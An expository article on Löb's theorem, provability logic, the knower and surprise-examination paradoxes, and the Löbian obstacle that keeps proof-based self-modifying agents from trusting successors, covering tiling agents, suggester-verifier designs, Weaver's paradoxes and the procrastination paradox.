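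If T is 1-consistent, it does not refute Con(T) either. This needs more than consistency, because PA* is consistent and proves ¬Con(PA*).

The second theorem also depends on which formula we use for "provable". T proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof, as Saitou and Noguchi confirm in their machine-checked treatment. Some number n codes a proof of ¬(0 = 1), and T can verify case by case that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code fails to be a Rosser proof, because n is smaller. This does not establish T's consistency in the ordinary sense, even though exactly the same sentences have Rosser proofs as ordinary ones if T is consistent. The proof of Löb's theorem used nothing about □ except D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma. Rosser provability must therefore violate D2 or D3, so T cannot prove all the same facts about Rosser proofs as it does about ordinary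 ones.

### Henkin's sentence

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable in T. Löb showed in a 1955 paper that it is. The equivalence implies that T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. H differs in this respect from its counterpart for truth, the truth-teller "This sentence is true", which can consistently be considered either true or false.

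| Sentence about truth | What follows | Sentence about provability in T | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar: "This sentence is not true" | a contradiction | Gödel's: "This sentence is not provable" | true, but not provable if T is consistent |
| Truth-teller: "This sentence is true" | nothing settles whether it is true | Henkin's: "This sentence is provable" | provable |
| Curry's: "If this sentence is true, then φ" | φ, whatever φ is | Löb's: "If this sentence is provable, then φ" | φ, if T proves □φ → φ |

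The top row is a special case of the bottom one, because "If this sentence is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "this sentence is not provable". Löb's sentence ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ. To see this, note that line 7 of the proof gives □ψ → □φ without using the assumption. In the other direction, φ implies ψ, so □φ implies □ψ. Hence □ψ and □φ are equivalent, and we can replace □ψ with □φ in ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). When φ is 0 = 1, the result is that T proves Gödel's self-referential sentence G equivalent to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

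### The logic of provability

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself. Line 7 and the equivalence for ψ show that □φ → φ implies ψ. By D1 and D2, □(□φ → φ) then implies □ψ, and by line 7 □ψ implies □φ. So T proves every sentence of the form

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This is the characteristic axiom of GL, the standard provability logic, named after Gödel and Löb. GL's other axioms are the laws of propositional logic and D2, and its rules are modus ponens and D1. D3 need not be an axiom because it follows from the rest.

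Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is arithmetically complete. GL proves a formula built from sentence letters, the connectives and □ if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences. Saitou and Noguchi have also checked this theorem by machine, and they know of no earlier mechanised proof.

GL does not contain □p → p, and adding it as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent, because D1 and Löb's axiom would then yield every p. In 1933, however, Gödel suggested treating provability with the modal logic S4, which does contain □p → p. His own second incompleteness theorem shows that S4 can't be right for proof in one fixed theory, but it does seem right for "known" and for "provable" in the everyday sense, in which nobody can prove a falsehood.

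### Montague's theorem

Suppose we add a new predicate N to the language of T, with two principles. First, N implies truth, so T proves N(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ. Second, N applies to whatever T proves, so if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ N(⌜φ⌝). The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that such a theory is inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D with T ⊢ D ↔ ¬N(⌜D⌝), and T proves the following.

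1. N(⌜D⌝) → D, because N implies truth.
2. N(⌜D⌝) → ¬N(⌜D⌝), from line 1 and the equivalence.
3. ¬N(⌜D⌝), from line 2.
4. D, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. N(⌜D⌝), because T has proved D. This contradicts line 3.

Tarski's theorem requires φ → True(⌜φ⌝) for every φ. Montague's requires the step from φ to N(⌜φ⌝) only when φ is a theorem, so his result is much harder to avoid. The provability predicate avoids the contradiction because T does not prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ. The truth predicate of FS avoids it because FS allows the step from "φ is true" to φ only when "φ is true" has been proved, and has no axiom that "φ is true" implies φ.

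Montague aimed his theorem at necessity. Quine had held that if we are to talk of necessity at all, we should treat "is necessary" as a predicate of sentences, like "is true" or "is short". But what is necessary is true, and what we can prove by logic and arithmetic is presumably necessary, so the theorem applies. Most logicians concluded that "necessarily" is an operator. It goes in front of a sentence to form a longer one, as "not" does, and never attaches to a sentence's name or code number, so the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to it. But an operator alone doesn't let us generalise. "Everything Ann proved is necessary" refers to sentences without stating them, and for that we need a predicate.

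Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, cites Walter Dean's objection that Montague's derivation makes contentious use of the rule for applying N to theorems. In line 5, Montague applies the rule to a sentence whose proof in T uses an axiom about N. Someone could hold that the theorems of pure arithmetic are necessary without holding that everything that follows from assumptions about necessity is necessary.

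Parent argues that the operator view is no safer. He takes q to be the proposition that q is not necessary, writes this as □(q ↔ ¬□q), with □ now meaning "necessarily", and derives a contradiction from it in a standard modal logic. The derivation is correct, but it hardly supports his suggestion that the logic is inconsistent. The logic refutes □(q ↔ ¬□q), just as ordinary logic refutes the existence of Quine's barber. Montague's case is different because the diagonal lemma guarantees that the sentence D exists.

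Patrick Grim also argues, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, that switching to operators does not by itself block the version of the paradox for knowledge. A language with both an operator for "necessarily" and a predicate for "true" illustrates the worry. It can express "is necessarily true", which is again a predicate of sentences, so something has to restrict the word "true".

### The knower

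Montague had published the version for knowledge three years earlier, with the philosopher David Kaplan. It asks for much less than the rule that covers all theorems. Let D now be equivalent to "Ann does not know D". (Kaplan and Montague worked with the negation of this sentence.)

1. If Ann knows D, then D, because nobody can know a falsehood.
2. So if Ann knows D, she does not know it. Hence she does not know it.
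3. That is D. So we have a proof of D, which uses only line 1 and some arithmetic.
4. Ann knows line 1, since she too is aware that nobody can know a falsehood.
5. Ann can follow the proof, so she knows D. This contradicts line 2.

Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, lists three conditions that produce the contradiction: what is known is true, this principle is itself known, and whatever can be proved from something known is also known. As Chow points out, the argument needs the third condition only for one explicit proof, which is a few lines long. Ann only has to be able to follow that proof, so the fact that nobody knows all the consequences of what they know is not a good reason to reject the condition here.

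We can look at the proof from outside and conclude that Ann does not know D, and therefore that D is true. This is fine as long as Ann is not one of us. If we replace "Ann" with "anyone", no outside position is left. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim uses the paradox to argue against the very idea of omniscience. Ann cannot be omniscient, because if D is true, there is a truth she does not know, and if D is false, she knows a falsehood.

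### Belief

Beliefs can be false, so line 1 fails if we put "believes" for "knows". In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that something nearly as bad happens to a reasoner who *thinks* that her beliefs are all true. Suppose that Ann

- believes elementary arithmetic and the logical consequences of what she believes,
- believes that she believes φ, whenever she does believe φ,
- believes "if I believe φ, then φ", for every φ.

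Let D be a sentence equivalent to "Ann does not believe D". Ann believes this equivalence, since it is a theorem of arithmetic. She also believes "if I believe D, then D". From these she infers "if I believe D, then I don't believe D", and so "I don't believe D". By the equivalence, she believes D. But then she also believes that she believes D, which contradicts her belief that she doesn't, and by logic she believes everything.

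This time the contradiction is only among Ann's beliefs. We can describe her without contradicting ourselves, but she believes that 0 = 1. She ought to give up her trust in her own beliefs. Most people get by without such trust, since they expect to be wrong about something.

Löb's theorem limits how much Ann can trust her own beliefs. If her beliefs obey the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, she can believe "if I believe φ, then φ" only if she also believes φ. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such a reasoner "modest". The word is a little misleading, because Ann has not chosen modesty. If she tried to be less modest by adopting that conditional for a φ she did not yet believe, she would come to believe φ.

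### A surprise examination in two days

Grim describes the knower paradox as a purified form of an older puzzle. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, and that the students will not be able to tell beforehand which day it will be on. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would know. With Friday ruled out, Thursday is the last possible day, so it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there can be no such exam. The teacher holds it on Wednesday, and they are all surprised.

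Chow counted nearly a hundred papers on the surprise examination puzzle by 1998, with no agreement on the solution or even on how to state the problem. Much depends on what "surprise" means. Suppose it means that the students cannot deduce the date in advance. If they may use only the premise that there will be an examination that week, they can rule out only the last day. To rule out the day before, they have to use the fact that a last-day examination would not be a surprise, and that comes from the announcement. So their argument works only if the announcement refers to itself and means "there will be an examination, and you will not be able to deduce its date from this very announcement".

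This is no reason to dismiss it, since the diagonal lemma supplies sentences of that sort. Chow gives a construction by Frederic Fitch for a week of two days. Write E₁ for "the examination is on day one" and E₂ for "the examination is on day two". The announcement S is equivalent to the claim that exactly one of these holds:

- E₁, and "if S, then E₁" is not provable;
- E₂, and "if S and not E₁, then E₂" is not provable.

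The students' argument now becomes a proof.

1. If S holds and the examination is not on day one, it is on day two. This follows from the definition of S.
2. Line 1 is therefore provable, which makes the alternative with E₂ false. So if S holds, the examination is on day one.
3. Line 2 is therefore provable, which makes the alternative with E₁ false too. So S is false.

On this reading the students are right, and the announcement contradicts itself. Many philosophers have objected that this can't be the solution, because the teacher did hold a surprise examination and so presumably told the truth. Chow replies that the teacher never meant S. The students had to read the announcement as S for their argument to work, but something weaker came true on Wednesday, such as that the examination would startle them.

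Others prefer to speak about knowledge directly. In the two-day version, the announcement is that the examination is on day one or day two, that if it is on day one the students won't know this the night before, and that if it is on day two they won't know this the night before, though they will know that day one has passed without it. Assume that nobody knows a falsehood, and that the students know all logical truths and whatever follows from what they know. Assume also that on the eve of day one they know that they will still know the announcement on the eve of day two.

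If the examination were on day two, the students would know the date on the eve of that day, because only day two would be left. This would contradict the announcement. The students can work this out on the eve of day one, so they know then that the examination will not be on day two and will therefore be on day one. Since what they know is true, the examination is on day one. But by the announcement they do not know that, so the assumptions contradict each other.

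Writers have most often given up the assumption that the students know the announcement is true once they have heard it. Chow compares the announcement to "It is raining, but John Doe does not know that it is raining". That may well be true, and a reliable friend may tell John so, but John can't know it. For a week of one day, the announcement becomes "There will be an exam tomorrow, but you do not know that", which the students can't know either.

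The paradox doesn't depend on the students remembering the announcement, since Chow cites a variant by the philosopher Roy Sorensen that takes place in a moment. Five students stand in a line, each seeing only the backs of those in front. The teacher puts a gold star on one back and silver stars on the other four, and announces that the student with the gold star must take the examination and will not know it until the line breaks up. If the student at the rear had the gold star, that student would see four silver stars and know, so it must be someone else. The same reasoning then rules out the others in turn, as before.

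### The assumption of consistency

Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, return to provability but object to how Fitch's version uses it. Because Fitch's S contradicts itself, the students can prove from it that the examination is tomorrow and also that it is on some other day, but nobody would say that they *know* it is tomorrow. Kritchman and Raz therefore count the students as knowing the day only if they can prove that the examination is on that day and cannot also prove that it is on another. Their new S is that there will be an examination, on a day that the students do not know, in this sense, the night before.

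Kritchman and Raz use a week of five days, but two are enough. Suppose day one has passed without an examination. The students can prove from S that it is on day two, because no other day is left. They know this only if they can't also prove that it was on day one, and they could prove both only if their premises were inconsistent. So they can no longer derive "the examination is not on day two". They can derive only

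if T together with S is consistent, then the examination is not on day two.

To rule out day two, the students would have to prove that the theory they are reasoning in, including S, is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, they can't do so unless it is inconsistent. They therefore can't prove that the examination will be on day one, and the teacher can hold it that day. On this diagnosis, the original argument went wrong by assuming that the students could prove the theory's consistency, which they had only taken for granted.

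The two-day announcement contains Gödel's sentence. Let A be the statement that the students can prove from S that the examination is not on day two. By the new definition of knowing, an examination on day two satisfies S exactly if A holds. If T contains no other information about the date, proving from S that the examination is not on day two therefore amounts to proving ¬A. So A is equivalent to "¬A is provable", and ¬A is equivalent to "¬A is not provable". Every sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to Con(T), so an examination on day two would satisfy the announcement only if T were inconsistent.

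Kritchman and Raz came to this diagnosis from a new proof of the second theorem, modeled on the students' argument. They start from Gregory Chaitin's result about the complexity of a number, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Chaitin showed that for each consistent theory T there is a limit L such that T never proves of any particular number that its complexity exceeds L. If T did, a program shorter than L bits could search T's proofs for the first such proof and print the number it is about, so that number's complexity would not exceed L. The argument is a precise form of Berry's paradox, about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words", a phrase that defines the integer in ten.

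Consider the numbers from 0 to 2^(L+1), and let m be how many of them have a complexity above L. There are too few short programs to print them all, so m is at least 1. Suppose m is exactly 1. Then every other number in the range has a short program that prints it, and T can prove this from the program's run. T could then prove by elimination that the remaining number has a complexity above L, which is impossible if T is consistent. So if T is consistent, m is at least 2.

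If T could prove its own consistency, it could prove outright that m is at least 2. The same argument would then show that m is at least 3, then 4, and so on until m exceeded the number of candidates, so T would be inconsistent. The value of m corresponds to the day of the examination, and each elimination of a day uses T's consistency again.

These formal analyses may not identify what the teacher's class got wrong. Earman (2021), in *A User's Guide to the Surprise Exam Paradoxes*, grants that the logicians' versions bring out features of provability, but complains that they do so through "contorted self-referential readings of the announcement". A teacher who promises a surprise examination is not talking about what follows from that promise in a formal theory. Chow in effect answers that the original wording is too vague for any single formalisation to be correct.

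Earman's complaint has some force in the two-day week. Nearly everyone believes, without having proved it, that ordinary mathematics is consistent. Students who extend this confidence to S will rule out day two and confidently expect the examination on day one. They will not be surprised in any ordinary sense when it comes, though by Kritchman and Raz's definition they did not know. The diagnosis fits a five-day week better, because confidence in consistency then rules out only Friday. Under S, the teacher may not use a day that the students can prove to be the one, but may use a day that they merely expect. On Wednesday night the students would expect a Thursday examination but have no grounds for ruling it out, so the argument would go no further back.

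## Why can a proof-based agent not trust a successor like itself?

Suppose a computer program acts in the world and can also rewrite its own code or build a better program to take over its work. Before doing either, it should make sure that the new version will pursue the same goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked what happens if the program requires a mathematical proof of this. They say that an agent "tiles" if it approves the building of an agent much like itself, which then approves another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

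They demand proof because small risks add up. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of damaging the program's goal, damage would be more likely than not after 69 rewrites. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some risk. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, relying on proofs a thousand times is no riskier than relying on them once. Computer chips are also predictable enough to allow exact proofs about what code will do.

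Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released their paper as an unreviewed draft and did not claim that a realistic AI would work like their model. They compared the problem to chess. Nobody can run a program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game, but someone who could not describe such a program would not understand chess well enough to write a practical one.

### The parent's argument

In the simplest version of the model, the parent and its successor reason in the same theory T, which contains PA and whatever the agents assume about the world. When we say an agent knows something, we mean only that the agent has proved it in its theory.

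Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved, or nothing of importance happens", so that doing nothing counts as safe. For each act available to the successor, let b be the sentence "the successor performs this act". The successor may perform the act only if it has found a proof of b → G in T. The parent follows the same rule, so before building the successor it must prove that if it does so, then G holds.

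The parent can't decide whether to trust a successor by predicting and checking each of the successor's acts. If it could predict them all, the successor would hardly be cleverer than the parent, and there would be little point in building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The parent may inspect the successor's code and draw conclusions about all its acts together, without relying on knowing which one the successor will choose.

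The natural argument, on the supposition that the parent builds the successor, goes as follows:

1. For every act, b → □(b → G). The successor's code lets it act only when it has a proof, so if it performs the act, a proof exists.
2. For every act, □(b → G) → (b → G). If T proves that the act is safe, then it is safe.
3. For every act, b → G. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. The successor either performs some act, in which case G follows by line 3, or performs none, in which case nothing of importance happens and G holds anyway. So G.

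The parent gets line 1 by reading code, and lines 3 and 4 are elementary logic. Line 2, the step from "the successor proved it" to "it is true", consists of instances of T's soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it already proves b → G. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an act is safe only if the parent could prove this without the successor's help, a limit called the Löbian obstacle.

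If T were inconsistent, it would prove that any act achieves the goal, including a disastrous one, and a successor that kept searching for proofs might find such a proof and act on it. The parent cannot use T to rule this out, because T cannot prove its own consistency. People who designed both agents might well be confident that T is sound and approve the successor on that basis, but T cannot include its own soundness as an axiom without becoming inconsistent.

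The obstacle blocks this general argument, but it does not rule out every successor. A parent could prove that three acts are safe and then build a successor that can take only those three. If it knew that the successor could never handle proofs above a certain length, it could also list all the proofs up to that length and check that none permits a harmful act. But in both cases the parent has to do the work it wanted to hand over.

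Researchers still regard the problem as serious. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) attribute the difficulties of tiling for logical agents to Löb's theorem and study agents that maximise expected utility instead.

### Suggester and verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent needs a proof that the goal will be achieved, which is more than anyone can expect in an uncertain world. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that needs only a proof that an action is at least as good, on average, as a safe default, but this agent faces the same obstacle.

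The agent makes an observation o and has to choose an action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of that choice, a number between 0 and 1 that averages the value of the possible outcomes according to their probabilities. The agent has a fallback policy f, which names a default action f(o) for each observation. The default may simply be to do nothing. It also has a suggester, a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action a and supplies a formal proof in T of the "target theorem":

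EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

A verifier checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a, and otherwise it takes f(o). If T is sound, this agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback policy, even if the suggester is malicious or broken. The design closely resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

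Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new version of the same design. The new version has its own suggester, its own fallback policy f′ and a verifier that checks proofs in a theory T′. After its next observation o′, it will take an action p(o′). EU′ measures expected utility from that point on.

Say the old fallback action is worth 0.4. After the rewrite, the new version will make one of two observations, each with probability one half. Its fallback action would be worth 0.5 after one of them and 0.3 after the other, an average of 0.4. The rewrite is therefore at least as good as the old fallback action, provided that the new version never does worse than its own fallback policy. This means that for each o′,

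EU′(o′, p(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

The old agent's theory T has to prove this inequality. T can prove from the new version's code that if the new verifier rejects the suggestion, the new version takes its fallback action, so the two sides are equal. T can also prove that if the verifier accepts the suggestion, the inequality has a proof in T′. To conclude that the inequality is true, T needs the soundness schema for T′, just as the parent did in line 2 of its argument. The probabilities make no difference, because the agent still has to trust a proof about them.

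If T and T′ are both ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then T lacks the soundness schema for T′, and the agent cannot justify the rewrite this way. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the soundness schema for itself, but by Löb's theorem, any such theory is inconsistent.

The theorem also shows what would go wrong in this agent. For every action a′ that the new version could take, T would prove

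EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

The new fallback policy would then be provably the worst possible, so any action would pass the verifier meant to protect the agent from a bad suggester.

The obstacle arises even when an agent does not want to change itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action includes the internal state in which it leaves the agent. An action that moves a robot's arm and leaves its code unchanged is therefore, for the purposes of the proof, a rewrite into an identical agent. The suggester has to show that this identical agent will make good choices in the future, which requires the same unavailable schema.

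### Seven rewrites

T cannot contain its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can contain it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a hierarchy that makes use of this, and Fallenstein and Soares work it out for their agent. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ is T₁ together with the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. In general, Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

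for every number k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k).

Each theory proves the soundness of the one below it but not its own, so Löb's theorem does not apply. All the theories are consistent if we assume, in addition to ZFC, that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove that ZFC is consistent.

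An agent that uses T₇ can now approve a successor that uses T₆. When this successor finds a proof, the parent knows from its extra axioms that the conclusion is true, so line 2 of the parent's argument is justified. The successor can then approve a version that uses T₅, and so on, reaching T₀ after seven rewrites. The last agent reasons in plain ZFC without the added schemas, so it can't use the argument again.

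We could start at level one billion instead of seven. But if every action that leaves the agent running counts as a rewrite, an agent that makes one decision a second would use up a billion levels in about 32 years. Starting at an infinite level does not remove the limit either. Let T_ω contain the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one, and after that only finitely many rewrites remain. The same happens from any higher starting point, because logicians number the infinite levels with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

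Successors also become weaker along the chain. Goodstein sequences, named after the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein, illustrate what they lose. A sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents written the same way. We get the next number by changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1. We then write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and continue, raising the base by 1 each time.

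Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, we get 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, then 4 − 1 = 3, and then 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², we get 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. This sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it also eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this general statement.

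For each starting number n, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. PA can also prove that it has such a proof for every n. It only lacks the step from "provable for every n" to "true for every n", which the soundness schema for PA supplies. So if we build the hierarchy on PA instead of ZFC, level 1 proves Goodstein's theorem and level 0 does not. Adding only the axiom that PA is consistent would not be enough, because a consistent theory may still prove that a sequence reaches 0 when it does not.

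A parent at level 1 could therefore run a program that depends on every Goodstein sequence ending, because it can prove that the program will always finish. Its successor at level 0 would have to reject it. The hierarchy built on ZFC keeps this theorem, because ZFC proves it, but loses others. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not. An agent that rewrites itself to become more capable would have to accept a theory that proves less at every step.

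### Knowing that a proof exists

An agent can run into the same difficulty without building a successor that acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four such situations, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In an interview with MIRI, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver said he calls them paradoxes because they are highly counterintuitive, though none leads to a contradiction.

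In all four, a machine M reasons in a theory S that includes PA, and □ means "provable in S". M may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. In the interview, Weaver gives the example of a spaceship, which M may build once it has proved A, "the ship will not blow up".

Weaver calls the simplest case naturalistic trust. M has an idea for proving A, but the details are tedious, so it writes a program to fill them in and check them, and proves that the program works correctly. The program reports that it has found a proof. M now knows □A, but it can't infer A. It has to go through the proof line by line, although it already knows that every line will be correct.

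Reflective trust involves no assistant. Suppose M has a short argument that a certain procedure would produce a proof of A in S. The proof would have more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe, so M will never see it. M knows that it could in principle prove A, but it is still not allowed to build the ship.

Weaver points out that both cases have an easy remedy, which is to change M's instructions so that whenever A licenses an action, □A licenses it too. M still can't infer A from □A, so the change doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. But M has proved □A in both cases, and that is now enough for it to build the ship.

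### Every case, but not all of them

The remedy fails when the licence is a general statement, such as "for every n, A(n)". M may be able to prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without being able to prove the general statement. For example, let A(n) be the statement that the first n digits of π do not contain a hundred 9s in a row. If A(n) is true for every n, a calculation can confirm each case, but there may be no single reason that covers all of them.

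Strangely, M can be forbidden to build a ship even when it has proved that, for each individual case, it can prove the ship safe. Suppose that S is PA, and that before each launch the ship's computer works through a Goodstein sequence from whatever number the crew has entered. The ship is safe if and only if this calculation always ends. M knows that for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends. But it does not know that every sequence ends, so it is not allowed to build the ship.

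Accepting provability as a licence does not help M here. The new instructions would let it act on

□(for every n, A(n)),

which means that one proof covers all the cases. But M has only

for every n, □A(n),

which means that each case has a proof of its own. In the case of reflective trust, M could have obtained a proof of A with enough time and paper. In the Goodstein case, no proof of the general statement exists in PA.

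Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether we could design a theory that avoids this. They call a theory reflectively coherent if it proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory S is reflectively coherent if it includes PA and has axioms a computer could list. His proof uses an argument he credits to the logician Solomon Feferman, and takes A(n) to be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S".

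1. We reason in S. Take any number n. Either it codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S or it does not.
2. If it does not, a finite calculation confirms this, and S can carry out the calculation. So S proves A(n).
3. If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. S has therefore proved that for every n, □A(n).
5. If S is reflectively coherent, it also proves that for every n, A(n).
6. But this means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so S has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.

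Line 3 shows why the result of line 4 is worth so little. S proves that A(n) is provable for every n, but partly by allowing for the possibility that everything is provable. A reasoner who already believes that S is consistent can ignore that possibility, and line 4 then adds nothing to their beliefs.

### One or the other

Weaver's remaining paradox, disjunctive trust, arises when M can prove that A is true or provable, but not which. His example in the interview uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Suppose M can prove that if the hypothesis is true, the ship will not blow up, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship will not blow up. M then knows A ∨ □A (where ∨ means "or"). Either A or □A would justify building the ship, so it hardly matters which holds, but M's instructions require it to have proved one of them, and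 it has proved neither.

Gödel's sentence G is an example. It is equivalent to "G is not provable", so if G is false, it is provable. S therefore proves G ∨ □G. But if S is 1-consistent, it does not prove G, □G, □□G, or G preceded by any larger number of boxes. A machine whose licence is G would have a proof that one of two sufficient conditions holds, but could not act on that proof.

We might add A ∨ □A to the list of licences. Call this sentence B. M may then prove B ∨ □B without proving B, and we would have to add that as well, and so on without end. The diagonal lemma seems to offer a way to cover all these cases at once, since it provides a sentence C with

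S ⊢ C ↔ (A ∨ □C).

C amounts to "A is true, or this sentence is provable", so S proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves C. This proof doesn't depend on what A is about, so C would let M build any ship, even if A were plainly false. The attempt to cover every case has produced a version of Henkin's sentence.

Weaver considers two other ways of changing M's instructions. One is to ignore the word "provable" when deciding what counts as a licence. M would treat a sentence as a licence for an action if deleting every □ from it gave a sentence that licensed the action. But deleting □ can turn a true sentence into a false one. PA proves

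□Con(PA) → □(0 = 1),

which is the second incompleteness theorem for PA. Without the boxes, this becomes Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

The other option is to give M a truth predicate, so that it can reason from A ∨ □A to the truth of A. Because of the liar paradox, we would have to restrict the predicate to sentences of the original theory S. M could then trust proofs in S, but it would now reason in a stronger theory, S⁺. If M learns that S⁺ proves A by an argument that uses the truth predicate, it can't infer A from that fact. Kripke's partial truth predicate doesn't solve this problem, since Löb's theorem applies to any consistent extension of S, whatever new vocabulary it contains.

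### Assistants and successors

Accepting □A in place of A works for an assistant that only proves theorems, but Weaver notes that a successor that acts for itself is a harder case. When the assistant reports a proof, M has to accept one particular conclusion, whereas before letting a successor act, M has to accept every conclusion on which the successor might ever act.

Applying the remedy to the parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model shows how this defeats it. Suppose the parent now requires only a proof that G is provable, □G, instead of a proof of G. It can then approve a successor that still requires a proof of G. The successor performs an act only when b → G is provable. If, whenever the successor performs the act, T can also prove b, the statement that it did so, then G is provable too. This gives the parent □G, which is all it now requires.

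But this successor is stricter than its parent. If it were equally lenient, the parent could conclude only □□G from its proofs, and the parent does not accept □□G. A parent that did accept □□G could build that successor, but not one exactly like itself. Each generation must therefore be one step less lenient than the one before, and a parent that accepts G with seven boxes in front of it can approve a line of seven successors, just as it could when it started from T₇.

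Changing the criterion does not avoid this problem if the parent and successor use the same criterion in the same theory T. Let C(b) be any criterion for an act b. To trust the successor's proofs in general, the parent would have to prove □C(b) → C(b) for every act b. By Löb's theorem, T would then already prove C(b) for every act, so the criterion would rule nothing out. Fallenstein and Soares's provably worst fallback policy is an example.

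Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by forbidding the second agent to act. It then serves only as a theorem-proving assistant, and M can use its results under the more generous licence. For a machine that rewrites itself, he says, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may change. For example, the machine might be allowed to improve how it searches for proofs, but not to change the part that decides which proofs license an action.

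## What goes wrong if an agent is simply given self-trust?

Giving the agent the missing trust as an axiom fails as a remedy for the Löbian obstacle, because a theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also describe a mistake that self-trust leads to even if nobody derives a contradiction from it.

Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it can safely leave the button for later. It trusts its own proofs, so in both cases it concludes that it will press the button eventually. It therefore sees no need to press now.

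At the next step the agent is in the same position, reasons the same way and again does nothing, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

### The button in the suggester-verifier model

The argument fits the agent with a suggester and a verifier. There is only one possible observation here, so we can leave it out of the notation. The two actions are "press" and "wait". EU(press) is 1, and pressing is also the fallback action. EU(wait) is the expected utility of whatever the agent, with its code unchanged, does at the next step. To wait, the agent needs a proof of the target theorem

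EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

Let a be the action the agent takes at the next step. If T contains its own soundness schema, T proves the following:

1. If the verifier rejects the next suggestion, a is the fallback action, so EU(a) = 1.
2. If the verifier accepts it, then T proves EU(a) ≥ EU(press). By the soundness schema this is true, so EU(a) ≥ 1.
3. Either way EU(a) ≥ 1. But EU(wait) = EU(a), so EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

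The suggester submits this proof, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. The same proof works at every later step.

If the agent always waits, then a is "wait", and the equation EU(wait) = EU(a) reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait). Any number satisfies this, much as the truth-teller can consistently be either true or false. The intended value is 0, since nobody ever presses the button, but the proof gives 1.

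T is inconsistent in this model, which explains why it proves something false. Fallenstein and Soares reply that the informal argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. Versions of this argument had already defeated two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one based on probabilities.

If T is ordinary ZFC, it lacks the schema and line 2 fails. The agent can't justify waiting with this argument, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest seeing the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. The lack of trust stops an agent from approving a harmless copy of itself, but it also stops the agent from leaving all the work to that copy. A good solution to the obstacle has to allow the approval and still prevent the procrastination.

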